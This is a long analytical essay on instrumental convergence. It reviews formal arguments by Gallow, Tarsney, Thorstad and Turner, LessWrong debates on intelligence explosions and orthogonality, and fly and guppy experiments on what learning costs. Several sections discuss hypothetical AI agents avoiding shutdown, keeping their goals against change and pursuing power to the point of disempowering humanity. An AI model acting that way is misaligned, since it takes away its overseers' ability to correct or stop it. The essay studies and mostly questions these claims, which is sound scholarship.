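Sia may also face a series of choices. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and she knows what they are, she will take the first only if she likes it best, so she has a nine in ten chance of waiting. Gallow concludes that, other things equal, Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices later.

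Gallow gets this result under both main theories of how a rational agent makes a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. In the prize game, most plans begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what she will choose at each later stage, so she compares today's prize with the best of the later ones.

The theories disagree about a variant of Newcomb's problem. Sia now wants only paper clips, and at the end of the game she can hand over one clip or keep it. People who can predict her perfectly have already given her 100 clips if they foresaw that she would hand one over, and none otherwise. They will tell her their prediction before she decides, unless she pays them 90 clips not to. Suppose Sia is a sophisticated evidential decision theorist. She knows that she would keep the clip after hearing the prediction, and that the predictors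 would have foreseen this and given her nothing. She therefore pays to stay ignorant, hands over one clip and ends up with 9. If she is resolute instead, she listens to the prediction, hands over one clip as planned and ends up with 99. Whether an agent should avoid free information can therefore depend on how well it keeps to its plans.

An act can allow Sia more choices later and still put her survival at risk. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so the bias favours playing.

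A similar mechanism biases Sia towards keeping her present desires, which is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's results support. Suppose she will later choose between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and that changing her desires now would make her choose Rome. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever holiday she now prefers. Because she may also like or dislike the change for its own sake, Rome with changed desires is a third outcome, which she compares with the better of the other two. If the values she places on the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, she has a two in three chance of keeping her desires. This counts against an enhancement that would change what Sia wants, which was Salib's worry, but not against one that only makes her better at getting it.

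Enhancement can also open up some choices and close off others. A Sia who learns navigation can plan voyages she could not have planned before, but she can't use the weeks she spends studying for anything else. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said that two biases work against each other in such cases. More plans begin with an act that allows more choices later, but those plans are also less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion, and thought the question was difficult.

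### What a model of enhancement needs

A reader of the draft objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action like enhancement, which makes an agent's later actions more effective. Gallow's Proposition 3 covers plans that include such actions, but it only compares complete plans two at a time. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, while another first improves Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan. The reader wanted to know how often the best of all her plans begins with improving her technology. That could be almost always, even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in every pair. In the prize game, for example, she is as likely to prefer taking the first prize as any particular plan that begins with waiting, but she will still probably wait.

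Gallow also assumes that Sia is ideally rational, which leaves no room for her reasoning to improve. A model of enhancement needs an agent that can be ignorant or make mistakes. Suppose a drinks machine has four levers, one each for tea, coffee, milk and soup, and Sia doesn't know which is which. Let the value she places on each drink be a random number between 0 and 1. Whichever lever she pulls, her drink will be worth 0.5 on average. If she were clever enough to work out the wiring, she would always get her favourite, and the highest of four such numbers averages 0.8. Unless she likes all four drinks equally, she has reason to accept the enhancement if she loses nothing by it. If she would lose more than 0.3 in value by accepting it, she will on average do better to pull a lever at random.

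The machine also casts doubt on Gallow's suggestion that enhancement leaves more to chance. Sia can predict what she will drink even though she can't predict which lever her cleverer self will pull, just as a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. If only the drinks matter to Sia, pulling a lever now scores 0.5 on Gallow's measure, while the enhancement scores 1. If she also cares which lever she pulls, the enhancement has more than one possible outcome, but it still helps, as free information does in Good's theorem.

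### The dispute over how to sample desires

Other readers of the draft objected to the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. People usually value similar worlds similarly. Someone who wants milk by noon will be almost as happy to get it at one minute past. Under Gallow's assumptions, a Sia who loves getting milk at noon is no more likely than any other Sia to like getting it a minute later.

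Assuming that desires are chosen at random can reverse the conclusion about whether an improvement is worth making. Suppose Sia stands on stone 0 in a long row of numbered paving stones and has three turns. On each turn she can move one stone left, move one stone right or stay where she is, so she can finish anywhere from −3 to 3. She could instead spend her first turn building a cart. On each of the other two turns, the cart can carry her five stones left, five stones right or nowhere, so she can finish on −10, −5, 0, 5 or 10. If Sia's desires for the stones are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the 11 stones she can reach is equally likely to be her favourite. She can reach six of them only on foot and four only by cart, so she is more likely to walk. But if she wants to get as far as possible in one direction, the cart is better because it takes her ten stones instead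 of three. Wanting as many paper clips as possible is like wanting to go far, while wanting exactly two paper clips is like wanting to stop on stone 2. The same question arises for a skill that would make Sia's later actions more effective.

Gallow acknowledged that critics could object to his way of assigning probabilities to desires, but asked which distribution they would use instead. He chose his with Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" in mind, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. But the thesis doesn't imply that all possible goals are equally common. In the paper, Gallow calls it a fair concern that an agent trained for a task may be especially likely to want to perform it, but he sets it aside and grants the random draw for the sake of argument.

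### Tarsney on power and self-improvement

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also draws desires at random but does not assume they are independent. He assumes only that swapping the values of any outcomes gives an equally likely set of desires, that the draw does not rule out any range of desires, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. The first assumption still prevents the draw from favouring desires that treat similar outcomes alike, so part of the objection to Gallow also applies to Tarsney.

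Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. In the simplest case, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does, and more. He proves that an agent with random desires is more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. If that situation widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even run a small risk to get it. The cart doesn't give Sia more power in this sense, because it can't take her to stone 2.

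Tarsney argues that gaining information fits this definition, including through self-improvements that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. As in Good's theorem, the agent can always ignore what it learns, so free information never reduces its options. This argument supports the useful claim more than Gallow's results do. Tarsney acknowledges that it is idealised, and that most real choices involve trade-offs in which each option rules out something that another allows.

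Trade-offs also limit what anyone can predict about an agent with unknown desires. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. The table shows the highest expected utility each agent can get.

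| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy agent does better by ruling out the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard agent does better by making its favourite more likely. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose. The same difficulty arises when an agent must choose between improving its forecasts and buying a stronger engine. Each would let it do things the other would not, so the better choice may depend on what it wants.

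Tarsney expects his results to be more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The ability to bring about any outcome would tempt most agents, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking such power required great sacrifices. This resembles the special case in which Bostrom expected an agent to value enhancement very highly. If even the strongest agents have powerful rivals, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about what they will do. He leaves it to future research to calculate how likely a random agent is to seek power when the attempt will probably fail and failure would leave the agent much worse off.

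### Thorstad's objections to counting desires

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents may also not pursue what would be valuable to have because they usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that predictions of catastrophe need the stronger premise that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point and compare such agents to states that seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because those states give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

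Thorstad also questions whether counting possible desires shows what agents are likely to want. His main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider all the ways of swapping an agent's rewards among the states it could be in. Roughly, they prove that at least as many of these arrangements favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

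Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. There it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most arrangements favour entering it. Anyone who trusts the count must then accept that designers could make most agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. One could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Gallow's bias towards more choices seems open to the same objection, because the ten prizes in his game might be ten nearly identical mugs.

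Thorstad adds that an agent's desires have a history. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't make it luck that he isn't one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of ways to arrange the values that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. He sees his argument as extending a lesson of Gallow's paper, that nobody can show agents will seek power in a troubling sense without substantive assumptions about what they are like and what motivates them.

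### The three claims under random desires

The claim that intelligence is useful still holds with some conditions. If an agent can be ignorant or make mistakes, a free improvement to its thinking will help it or at least do no harm, whatever it wants from the outcome, provided it keeps its desires, sticks to its plans and doesn't mind the improvement itself. Even a Sia with independently drawn desires gains from understanding the drinks machine. This is compatible with Gallow's even odds between pairs of acts, because enhancement gives Sia new plans and she needs only one of them to be better than what she could do before.

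Choosing desires at random cannot show whether enhancement is worthwhile, because what an agent gives up for an enhancement and how much it improves later choices also depend on the agent's situation, including how much time it has left. Gallow says he knows a natural way to assign probabilities to desires but not to the decisions an agent might face. Neither he nor Tarsney says how often agents face decisions in which enhancement is worth what they give up for it.

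The claim that intelligence is the best means to almost any goal fails. The Sia who is fetching milk does better to get the milk than to improve her mind, and infinitely many other desires would also make enhancement the wrong choice in a given decision. A narrower version of the claim could still be true of agents that want as much as possible of something and have a long time to get it, but it would need evidence that they would gain more from spending their next unit of resources on intelligence than on tools, energy or protection.

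## Two online disputes about whether selection favours intelligence

A random draw of desires cannot show how often intelligence is a net benefit, but natural selection has left a record of what benefited organisms. Two LessWrong writers, in disputes fifteen years apart, drew opposite lessons from that record. In 2011 a commenter argued that high intelligence has very rarely been worth the resources it takes. In 2026 an essayist argued that selection among agents able to improve themselves ultimately favours intelligence over every other goal.

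### The 2011 post

The earlier dispute took place under *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, posted by a user called XiXiDu. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which a machine makes itself more intelligent and uses the added intelligence to find the next improvement. XiXiDu doubted that each improvement would be worth the resources it required when the machine could instead act at once or acquire better sensors.

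XiXiDu compares intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries that nobody knows to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the discoveries may also lie further apart once the nearest ones have been found. Suppose each improvement doubles a machine's search speed. The next improvement then takes as long to find as the last if it is twice as far away, but 50% longer if it is three times as far away. If the distance keeps tripling, each step takes longer than the one before. The machine must also use the intelligence it already has to get the resources for its first improvement.

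In the post, XiXiDu grants that an intelligent agent has advantages over evolution, since it can think ahead, run experiments, copy other agents' solutions and cross gaps that selection cannot. But XiXiDu holds that intelligence and evolution both depend on luck for anything truly new, and takes evolved altruism and the agility of birds as signs that intelligence is not far ahead. One commenter objected that innovation is more common where there are more scientists with more time for research, which would be odd if luck explained most of it. XiXiDu also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, but programs have since done so.

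*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a 2012 follow-up, compares an intelligence explosion to an antimatter bomb. Half a gram of antimatter would match the Hiroshima bomb, but the post estimates that producing that much would take 2 billion years. The bomb is physically possible but would require far too many resources. XiXiDu does not claim to know whether the same is true of greater intelligence, and both posts contain the sentence "We simply don't know if intelligence is instrumental or quickly hits diminishing returns."

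### The argument from rarity

A commenter addressed as Logos replied that general intelligence is useful by definition, because it is the ability to acquire, organise and apply information. A more sceptical commenter agreed that it is useful, but wrote that only a few tens of species had developed intelligence, which suggests that it generally takes a lot of resources. The sceptic argued that more intelligence might help a machine achieve its goals but still not be worth the effort of acquiring it. The sceptic called this evidence weak and accepted that the material a mind is made of also matters, but thought the basic point was sound.

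The inference needs four premises:

1. High intelligence is rare among organisms.
2. Most lineages could have evolved much more intelligence than they did.
3. When a lineage can evolve more intelligence, and the benefit to fitness exceeds the cost, selection usually produces it.
4. Intelligence has much the same costs and benefits for other agents as it has for organisms.

The first three imply that much more intelligence would not have been a net benefit in most lineages. The fourth extends this conclusion to agents in general.

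Whether intelligence is rare depends on what counts as intelligence. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter described cats shut in a box with a trick latch. They get out faster with practice, but their times fall gradually, without the sudden drop one would expect if they had understood the latch. The same commenter thought that very few animals experiment in a more purposeful way, and listed great apes, crows and their relatives, keas (a kind of parrot), and possibly elephants and dolphins. By that standard, high intelligence is rare. But the cats still learn, and nearly all animals have some kind of nervous system. The record therefore fits diminishing returns, in which a little cognition is a net benefit to most animals but a lot of it is a net benefit to only a few.

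Another commenter saw a trend towards intelligence because the largest brains on Earth have been growing for about 500 million years. But the maximum brain size can increase even while most species' brains stay the same size. If the first brains were close to the smallest possible size, they had little room to shrink, so the maximum would rise even if increases and decreases were equally common.

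The premise that most lineages could have evolved much more intelligence is harder to defend. Selection works by small steps and has no foresight, so each step must improve fitness immediately, as XiXiDu's post acknowledges. Suppose a bird needs a larger skull before it can have a larger brain. An ordinary bird has a fitness of 100, a bird with only the larger skull 97, and a bird with both 110. Selection removes the large-skulled birds before the larger brain can evolve, whereas a designer with foresight would accept the temporary loss of 3 for the eventual gain of 10. Such a lineage lacks a larger brain because selection could not reach it, so the absence is not evidence about how useful a larger brain would have been.

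One participant thought it was a mistake to call evolution blind, and cited the Baldwin effect. Animals that learn a useful behaviour survive more often, and selection then favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn. Learning can so guide evolution towards behaviour that animals can already learn, but it helps less in the case of the bird, because the bird cannot practise using a brain it does not have.

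The third premise is the safest, at least where the benefit is large and every step towards it is useful. But it also assumes enough time, and Logos noted that abstract general intelligence has existed for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. Some lineages may not have evolved it yet.

The rarity of high intelligence is weaker evidence against its usefulness if most evolutionary routes to it are closed. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts with even odds on whether high intelligence is usually or seldom a net benefit to organisms. They give it a 95 percent chance of being rare if it is seldom a net benefit, and a 20 percent chance if it usually is and most routes are open. Its actual rarity should then raise their confidence in "seldom" from 50 to about 83 percent. If most routes are closed, intelligence would probably be rare either way. With 80 percent in place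 of 20, their confidence should rise only to about 54 percent. The sceptic seems right to call the evidence weak unless somebody can show that the routes were open.

### "Evolution has a different goal"

Logos objected to drawing conclusions about designed agents from organisms, because selection favours fitness rather than intelligence and has never produced an atomic bomb or a Saturn V rocket. Logos thought that evolution could teach us about designers who seek intelligence only if organisms had been under severe selection for intelligence.

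This reply is not enough on its own. If intelligence helps with almost any goal, including counting sand and making paper clips, as the disputed thesis claims, then it should help with reproduction too. Finding food, avoiding predators and choosing mates all give an animal something to predict or plan. Reproduction also has no natural stopping point, like the unbounded goals for which Bostrom expected intelligence to be most valuable. Anyone who says that intelligence serves almost every goal but seldom helps reproduction enough to outweigh its drawbacks has to explain the exception. If the explanation is that brains take a lot of resources to grow and run, that demand may create exceptions among other goals as well.

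Evolution provides evidence about only one goal, reproduction, and a defender of the thesis could point out that "almost any" allows exceptions. But nobody chose reproduction to make the thesis look wrong, and no other goal has a record of comparable length.

The sceptic added that designed agents will not usually aim at intelligence either. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips will make itself only as intelligent as is best for making them, just as the gardener stopped buying courses when she could get more vegetables for her money at the market. Logos answered that a designed intelligence must value intelligence, because its designer worked to give it some. But the designer's work doesn't show that more intelligence would be better, any more than a clockmaker's work to make a clock accurate to the second shows that anyone would gain from accuracy to the millionth of a second.

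### Differences in cost and copying

The reply is stronger if it appeals to how selection works and to the drawbacks of intelligence. The bird's skull illustrates one way selection differs from design because, unlike selection, a designer can accept a temporary loss for a later gain.

Another commenter brought up scale, comparing a robot vacuum cleaner with a power station. Suppose a computer that draws 1 kilowatt makes whatever it controls 5 percent more efficient. It wastes energy if it controls the vacuum cleaner, which uses a few watts, but saves a great deal if it controls the power station. It breaks even when it controls something that uses 20 kilowatts. Most animals' brains control little beyond their own bodies. A human body at rest uses roughly 100 watts, so a change to the brain that saves 5 percent of that must use less than 5 watts to save energy overall. An agent that runs factories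 could use far more energy to get the same percentage gain and still save energy overall.

Logos also argued that once somebody has found a more intelligent design, they can copy it almost without limit. The sceptic replied that the energy needed to find the design was irrelevant, because every copy still takes resources to run. Copying does spread the energy used in discovery over many copies, without reducing what each one needs to run. But organisms also copy their designs when they reproduce, so this difference is smaller than Logos suggests.

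The larger difference is that each new animal has to do its own learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation perform many billions of learning steps between them, but the results are lost when they die. The next generation inherits only a slight change in the balance of traits. Suppose a skill takes 20 units of food to learn and brings in 15 over an animal's life. No animal gains by learning it. If one machine could learn the skill and pass it to 99 others without using any more units, the hundred machines would bring in 1,500 units after using only 20. People avoid part of the loss by teaching one another, though each pupil still has to spend time learning.

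Designers may face obstacles too. Laying out circuits involves a version of finding the shortest round trip through many cities, and managing a computer's memory involves a version of colouring a network so that no two neighbours match. Nobody knows a method that solves either problem quickly in every case. If none exists, the sceptic suggested, efforts to improve hardware and software might soon bring sharply diminishing returns. But the sceptic conceded that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier, and another commenter observed that hardware and software had been improving quickly anyway.

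Ample energy, foresight and copied learning therefore weaken the inference from organisms to machines. But these advantages depend on a machine's circumstances. A machine with a small battery, a short working life and no other machines to share its learning with is in much the same position as an animal.

### Nick Land and the 2026 essay

The second dispute concerns Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also gives a strong form, that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. If an alien offered a million dollars for every paper clip, people would have no special difficulty thinking of ways to make a lot of them. A mind that wanted paper clips for their own sake could reason in the same way.

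The British philosopher Nick Land rejects the idea that intelligence will serve whatever goal an agent starts with. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) sets out and defends his view. Self-preservation, resources and greater capability begin as means to other ends, but on Land's account selection turns them into ends. Intelligence is the highest of these because it improves all the other means. The essay predicts that the resulting agents will want more intelligence, but not that they will be kind to people or share human morality.

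The essay's main argument is that keeping a narrow goal takes effort. A machine that wants paper clips has to preserve the concept of a paper clip while its understanding of physics changes. It has to keep caring about paper clips after discovering that it does so by an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive. Rivals that aim directly at becoming more capable don't have to do any of this, so they should win in the end. The essay also distinguishes intelligence, which helps an agent adapt to new niches, from adaptations such as claws, which are useful in particular ones.

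An obvious answer is that the paper-clip machine can pursue science and computing power as means, for as long as they help. The essay accepts this but holds that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprise. Even if the machine's motives do not survive, the argument has a gap, because wanting intelligence for its own sake can also be a burden. If the gardener loved courses for themselves, she might spend all €400 on them and harvest less than 60 extra kilograms. A neighbour who treated courses as a means would get 125 kilograms from the same money and would win a competition decided by vegetables. The essay's argument therefore needs returns on intelligence to stay higher than returns on everything else, which restates the claim that intelligence is the best means to almost any goal.

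*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier post, also argues that an AI that stopped making useless paper clips would have an advantage over those that continued, and would eventually displace them. It compares an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which a puff of wind will sooner or later knock over. The same gap appears here, because the AI that wins is the one best at existing. Selection favours staying in existence almost by definition, but it favours intelligence only where that helps an agent continue to exist.

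Neither argument refutes Arbital's strong form, because a goal can be easy to give to an intelligent agent and still put that agent at a disadvantage later. The 2026 essay accepts that a brilliant paper-clip maximiser is possible and disputes only that training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce one.

The essay also considers a machine with a narrow goal, such as making paper clips, that defeats all its rivals early and then prevents new ones from arising. It argues that the machine would still need intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and control its descendants, and so would have reason to value intelligence as a means. But unless some of those descendants became rivals, no competition would remain to select against that goal.

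### Ants and islands

In the comments, a reader offered ants as a counterexample. Ants are very successful because they suit their particular environments well, even though evolution adapts them slowly. Small artificial agents could reproduce faster, using almost no resources, and copy useful mechanisms from competitors more reliably than genes allow. The reader thought that huge numbers of simple, varied and quickly changing agents might outcompete very intelligent ones.

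The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the reachable universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This reply shifts the subject from the essay's original question, which was which agents selection favours. An ant colony can persist and multiply for millions of years without controlling anything beyond its surroundings. The reply is stronger when one agent can succeed only by defeating another, as when two machines need the same power supply. Even then, the more intelligent side must be able to remove the other with the resources it can spare, and people have often failed to get rid of ants.

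Most lineages besides ants have also done without high intelligence. *On the unlikelihood of intelligent life*, another LessWrong post, quotes an argument in which isolated landmasses serve as repeated experiments. Life evolved separately for between 10 and 100 million years in half a dozen places, including New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America. None of them, according to the argument, produced anything more human-like than what was there at the start. If selection generally led towards intelligence, several of these places should have shown some movement towards it.

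Resemblance to humans is a poor measure of intelligence, however. New Zealand is home to the kea, which the 2011 thread listed among the few animals that can learn to solve a problem by watching another animal do it. The landmasses also began with different plants and animals, so some may have lacked a promising starting point. These natural experiments still count against the idea that most lineages evolve towards intelligence within 100 million years, but they do not rule out that intelligence occasionally arises and then changes everything else.

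A defender of the essay could answer that its claim covers agents that improve themselves in rich environments, and that no animal can redesign its own brain. Ants and island species would then not refute the claim, but the essay's own use of biology would also be weaker. The essay cites humans as evidence that goals expand as intelligence grows, from exploring the next valley to mapping the cosmos. But it also mentions monasteries, birth control and concern for animal welfare, which suggest that intelligent agents can come to want many different things. Birth control also reduces the number of descendants, on which natural selection depends.

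The essay lists several findings that would count against its thesis, such as agents optimising for intelligence routinely losing to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. Biologists cannot test this directly in organisms, because none is known to pursue intelligence for its own sake, but they can compare animals that learn better with relatives that learn worse and see which leave more young.

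## Flies, guppies and pheasants: what better learning costs an individual

Biologists compare good and poor learners of the same species in two main ways. In a breeding experiment, they breed a line of animals that learns better and check whether the genes for better learning bring other changes with them. In a field study, they test how well individual animals learn, then follow them to see which survive and breed among real predators and food shortages.

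Better learning can disadvantage an animal in three ways. First, the animal has to grow and maintain the tissue that learning needs, even if it never learns anything. Second, using the ability takes time and energy, and beginners make mistakes. Bumblebees, for example, need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently. Third, a better learner may behave in ways that are more likely to get it killed.

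### Fruit flies bred to learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, then at the University of Fribourg, bred fruit flies for learning, starting from 2,000 wild flies from Basel. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes the procedure. In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on jelly made from orange juice or pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. A fly that remembered which fruit to avoid therefore left more descendants. The bitter fruit changed every generation, so an inborn preference for one fruit brought no lasting advantage.

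Eight populations went through this selection, and eight control populations were kept the same way but without quinine. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours earlier. In a later test, they changed their preference after a single 45-minute exposure to quinine, while the controls needed 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. After 315 minutes, both groups had learned equally well, so selection had made the flies learn faster without raising the level they could reach. The selected flies also remembered the lesson for at least three hours, while the controls showed no sign of remembering it after two.

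The improvement was fairly general. The selected flies also learned better when choosing between apple and tomato, and Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they became better at associating an airborne smell with violent shaking. Mery estimated that by the twenty-third generation, better learning gave them a 15 percent fitness advantage over the controls under the experiment's conditions.

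Mery then tested whether developing a better ability to learn put larvae at a disadvantage, even though they had never faced a learning task. He put ten eggs from a selected or control line into a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, and varied the amount of yeast they had to share. With 125 milligrams of yeast, about 70 percent of the eggs became adults, and the selected larvae did as well as the controls. With 50 or 25 milligrams, the selected larvae did clearly worse. According to Kawecki, when food was very short, control flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies only about 55 percent in theirs. That is four control flies for every white-eyed survivor, but only 1.2 selected flies. A 15 percent advantage in choosing where to lay eggs would hardly make up for a loss that large, though wild larvae may not always be so short of food.

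The comparison used five selected and five control lines. Inbreeding could have weakened some of them, particularly after a laboratory insecticide accident left one line with only about 20 adults. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested this by crossing lines within each group, which should have restored the vigour of inbred larvae. The crosses competed no better than the original lines, so inbreeding does not explain the difference.

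The result suggests why flies had not already evolved to learn this well. In the selection experiment, the researchers gave the larvae plenty of standard food, so larvae that competed poorly for it lost nothing. Wild flies lay many eggs on small, short-lived patches of food, where the same genes could do more harm than good. The earlier dispute about rarity was over whether selection could have produced more intelligence or had no route to it. In this species, selection was able to improve this kind of learning, and did so in about 20 generations.

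Mery found that learning evolved even when the same fruit was the good one in every generation and instinct could have supplied the right choice. In that experiment, the opportunity to learn slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. Kawecki's tentative explanation is that the flies already leaned towards orange, so learning led nearly all of them to choose it and their inborn differences mattered less. They leaned away from pineapple, and those with the weakest bias against it were the easiest to teach, so learning magnified the inborn differences. The Baldwin effect, by which learning guides evolution, therefore seems to depend on where a population starts.

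### Learning and lifespan

In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found that the selected flies' lives were also 15 percent shorter on average than the controls'. Kawecki's review gives 15 percent for females and 10 percent for males. Burger and colleagues then tested flies bred for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40 percent less well than their own controls, though the difference disappeared with age.

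Learning and larval growth also trade off whichever one researchers select for. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes flies bred to develop on very poor food. They grew faster and survived better on it than their controls but, Kawecki reports, learned less well as adults. Because the trade-off appears under both kinds of selection, it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of fly lines.

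The cause is still uncertain. Learning may take energy from growth and repair, or some genes may affect both learning and ageing for unrelated reasons. Biologists call such multiple effects pleiotropy. Mery could not completely rule out a third possibility, that harmful genes lay next to useful ones on the same chromosome and spread with them, but he thought this unlikely because the population had started from so many wild flies.

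The shorter lifespan probably matters less to wild flies than the larval handicap because, as Kawecki points out, they rarely live long enough to grow old. Kawecki also notes that, in benign conditions, the selected flies developed as quickly as the controls, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young. Separate experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitic wasps.

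Not every species seems to lose so much by learning better. *What are the costs of learning* describes a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, that researchers bred within ten generations to learn quickly. The wasp's brain did not get larger, and it showed only modest trade-offs in traits such as lifespan and egg production. Faster learning can therefore come from changes in how a brain works, without much additional tissue.

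### The cost of using a memory

To find an operating cost, researchers must compare animals that use their ability to learn with otherwise similar animals that don't. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, took two samples of 100 flies from each of five selected and five control lines. One sample had to learn every day which fruit had been made bitter with quinine, and the bitter fruit changed daily. The other sample lived the same way but without quinine. All the flies spent their nights on plain agar with a little yeast, so that food was scarce.

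From about the twelfth day of the 24-day experiment, the selected flies in training laid progressively fewer eggs than untrained flies from the same lines. Training had no such effect on the control lines, which learned almost nothing from it, so contact with quinine was probably not the cause. The effect varied widely among the five selected lines, and egg-laying fell clearly in only two of them. Survival did not differ between the groups.

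Mery and Kawecki considered two main explanations for the lost eggs. The flies may have used energy for learning that would otherwise have gone into eggs, or they may have come to distrust both fruits and held their eggs back. If distrust were the cause, the lines that laid the fewest eggs should also have learned worst. Instead, by the end of the experiment, the lines that still learned best had lost the most eggs. This favours the energy explanation but doesn't settle it, because the experiment covered only five lines and included no measurement of energy use.

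Another experiment implicates memory formation more directly. Flies form two kinds of lasting memory, only one of which requires making new proteins. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, found that flies became more vulnerable to drying out after forming the protein-dependent kind, but not after forming the other. In a news summary of the experiment, Fagan (2005) reports that flies with the protein-dependent kind died about four hours, or 19 percent, earlier than other flies when left without food and water.

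Hungry flies seem to avoid this burden by not forming lasting memories. National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die* describes how Plaçais and Preat used heat-sensitive proteins to switch on neurons that help form these memories. Starved flies could then form them again, but training shortened their lives by about a third. Smells alone or shocks alone did them no harm. Stopping memory formation when food runs out has the same effect as Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop computing, though the fly does not have to calculate anything.

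Evidence from bees is mixed. Watrobska (2026) reports that training designed to produce long-term memories was associated with lower survival in honeybees, but that a 2024 study of bumblebees found no trade-off between investment in learning and reproductive success.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. According to the expensive-tissue hypothesis, a species can therefore evolve a larger brain only by reducing the energy used by another demanding organ, such as the gut. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* by breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. Because a brain can be weighed only after death (*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*), the researchers let the pairs breed before killing them and weighing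 their brains. They then bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest relative brain sizes. The experiment began with three stocks of 75 pairs and produced a large-brained and a small-brained line from each.

The guppy lines differed by 9 percent in relative brain size after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a test of numerical learning. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) later found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males did.

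The large-brained lines also had fewer offspring and smaller guts, especially in the males. The offspring were no smaller than those of the other lines, as *Being smart comes at a price* notes, so the large-brained fish did not have fewer young to make each one bigger. Leslie Aiello, one of the anthropologists who proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic for *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies, because other species may meet the demands of large brains in other ways.

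A laboratory tank gives guppies few opportunities to use a better brain, so Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put large- and small-brained guppies together in six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which prey on guppies in the wild (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, 2015). They counted the survivors every week for five months. Survival was 13.5 percent higher among large-brained females than among small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference to survival among males.

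The females' advantage may come partly from taking fewer risks. Guppies often approach a predator to inspect it, which is dangerous. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator, while males again showed no effect of brain size.

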